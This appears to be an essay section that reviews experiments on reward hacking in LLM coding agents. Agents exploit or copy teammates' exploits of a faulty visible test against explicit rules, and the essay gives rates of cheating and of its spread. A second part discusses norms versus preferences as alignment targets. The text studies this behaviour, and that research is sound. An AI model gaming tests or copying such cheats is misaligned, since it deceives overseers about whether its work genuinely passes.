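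### When a team's practice overrides a rule

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents who saw teammates break a rule. They had the rule from the start, whereas the agents at the lake made their own. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if the task was impossible.

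The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents. Most ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which produced the following results in separate experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| The sentence, and a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
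| A teammate's cheat, with neither the sentence nor a mark | 64% |
| The same, and a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat | 21% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Cheating also spread without any marks of acceptance. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, 11 percent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30 percent three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

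Vaid interprets this as a descriptive norm, in which agents do what they see others do, especially if the system approves. The results also fit other explanations.

Learning how to cheat may be one reason agents copied their teammates' cheats, but it doesn't seem to be enough to explain the copying. A teammate's cheat contains working code for a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. However, when agents working alone saw a cheat as an anonymous snippet, the number who cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

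Another possible explanation is that the agents learned what was allowed. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating to 44 percent before the agents had seen anyone cheat, and some agents wrote that past records suggested the approach was acceptable. However, the sentence may also have given the agents what Anagnou and Salge would call a stake in having work accepted, which competed with the rule. The audit line is similarly ambiguous because it reported both a reversal and a penalty. Fewer agents may have cheated because they no longer thought it was permitted, or because they might be punished.

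The evidence that the agents formed a norm of their own is weaker. Teammates could not reward or punish one another, and an automated check or a reviewer gave the marks. The cheater's approval had no apparent effect, since 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater recommended the method in the chat and 54 of 84 cheated when nobody did. The honest teammate's warning had a large effect, but it mentioned both the faulty test and the rule, so the agents could have been responding to the information or to what they thought their teammates expected.

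The networks then moved on to a second problem, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. The effect seems to have depended largely on what was in the agent's own conversation, which is not how an established group norm would normally work.

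The experiment therefore shows that seeing a violation can lead agents to break a rule they would usually follow. The accepted cheats probably influenced agents mainly by changing what they thought was permitted, and partly by showing them how to cheat. In the unmarked networks, it is hard to separate imitating teammates from learning their method. Another experiment could separate the two by showing agents that teammates had cheated without showing them the code. To test for a norm, it would also have to let teammates react to one another's choices.

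People in Gächter and colleagues' red-light task also broke the rule more often after seeing others break it. The effect on GPT-5.6 Luna was much larger, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

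### Norms or preferences as the target of alignment

Vaid's agents had a clear rule, and many broke it once others had. This bears on a wider dispute about what developers should try to align AI systems with, that is, whose standards the systems should reliably act on. A common answer is people's preferences. For a single user, the system should do what the user prefers. For many people, it should maximise a weighted sum

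U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + …

where Uᵢ(x) measures how much person i prefers outcome x. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a sum of this kind follows if everyone, including the system, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

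1. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people and not the foundation of it.
2. Preferences change over time and between contexts, and some result from addiction or oppression. A system that serves preferences needs some other standard to decide which ones count.
3. Adding up everyone's preferences requires a common scale that people are unlikely to agree on, an enormous amount of computation, and a developer willing to serve everyone impartially.
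4. People who disagree about values can still agree on what a system in a particular role should and should not do.
5. So each kind of system should follow norms for its role that the people it affects have negotiated.

A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already use something like these standards. When people rate a model's answers during fine-tuning, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. The ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants, even though engineers call them preferences.

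The second premise is convincing, and it fits Edelman and colleagues' objection that rankings leave out people's reasons. But it only shows that preferences need a further standard, which could equally be a value or a norm. The case for norms depends mainly on the fourth premise, which is plausible for traffic, where nearly everyone wants to avoid crashes, but less plausible for an assistant that answers questions about abortion.

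Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many social norms are oppressive, and pluralistic ignorance can sustain unpopular ones. They therefore recommend deriving norms from fair agreement rather than copying existing ones. On the stricter version they favour, developers would have to justify the norms to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. In their example, most users might enjoy an AI system that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto.

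*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) replies that a fair procedure is not enough, because negotiators with harmful values may reach an agreement that endorses those values. It argues for minimum standards that are not open to negotiation, which would protect people whom a majority wants to mistreat. But someone still has to decide what those standards are, and people whose preferences they exclude may not accept them.

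Norms also leave gaps, because no agreement covers every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow the norms people *would* agree on. To work these out, it has to predict what each party wants and how much each would give up, so it still needs preferences as evidence, even if they aren't its target. Gaps also open as circumstances change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that preference training ties a model to people's judgements at one time, while users and the world keep changing. Training a model once on a list of norms would have the same problem.

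People may also fail to agree on any norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that this often does little harm, because each party can run its own system as long as the effects on others are small. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when those effects are large, but argue that people can agree on minimum safety standards more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes. The comparison with preferences is fair, but easier agreement doesn't help someone whom the stronger parties leave out of the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that giving everyone a say would require new political institutions.

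Even with an agreed set of norms, training might not make a system follow them as norms. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that if training only penalizes violations, the system holds the norm "as a price" and complies only while doing so is to its advantage. The robot with a penalty had the same weakness, since it ran the light once punctuality mattered enough. The paper exempts training on demonstrations from this part of the argument, because demonstrations don't penalize anything. However, a trained system may keep obeying after the penalties stop, like the fined robot that never tried running the light again, so a norm that training enforced as a price need not work like one afterwards.

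*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that no system built on optimisation can respond to norms. A recording played in court may contain the same words as a witness's testimony, but only the witness is bound to tell the truth. According to the paper, the difference between a model and an agent that respects norms matters even when they behave alike, because the resemblance breaks down in new situations, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict.

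That answer turns a claim about what optimisation makes impossible into a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence so far is mixed. In this task, most of the models Vaid tested broke the rule when it conflicted with a teammate's success, but Claude Opus 5.5 kept to it under the same pressure.
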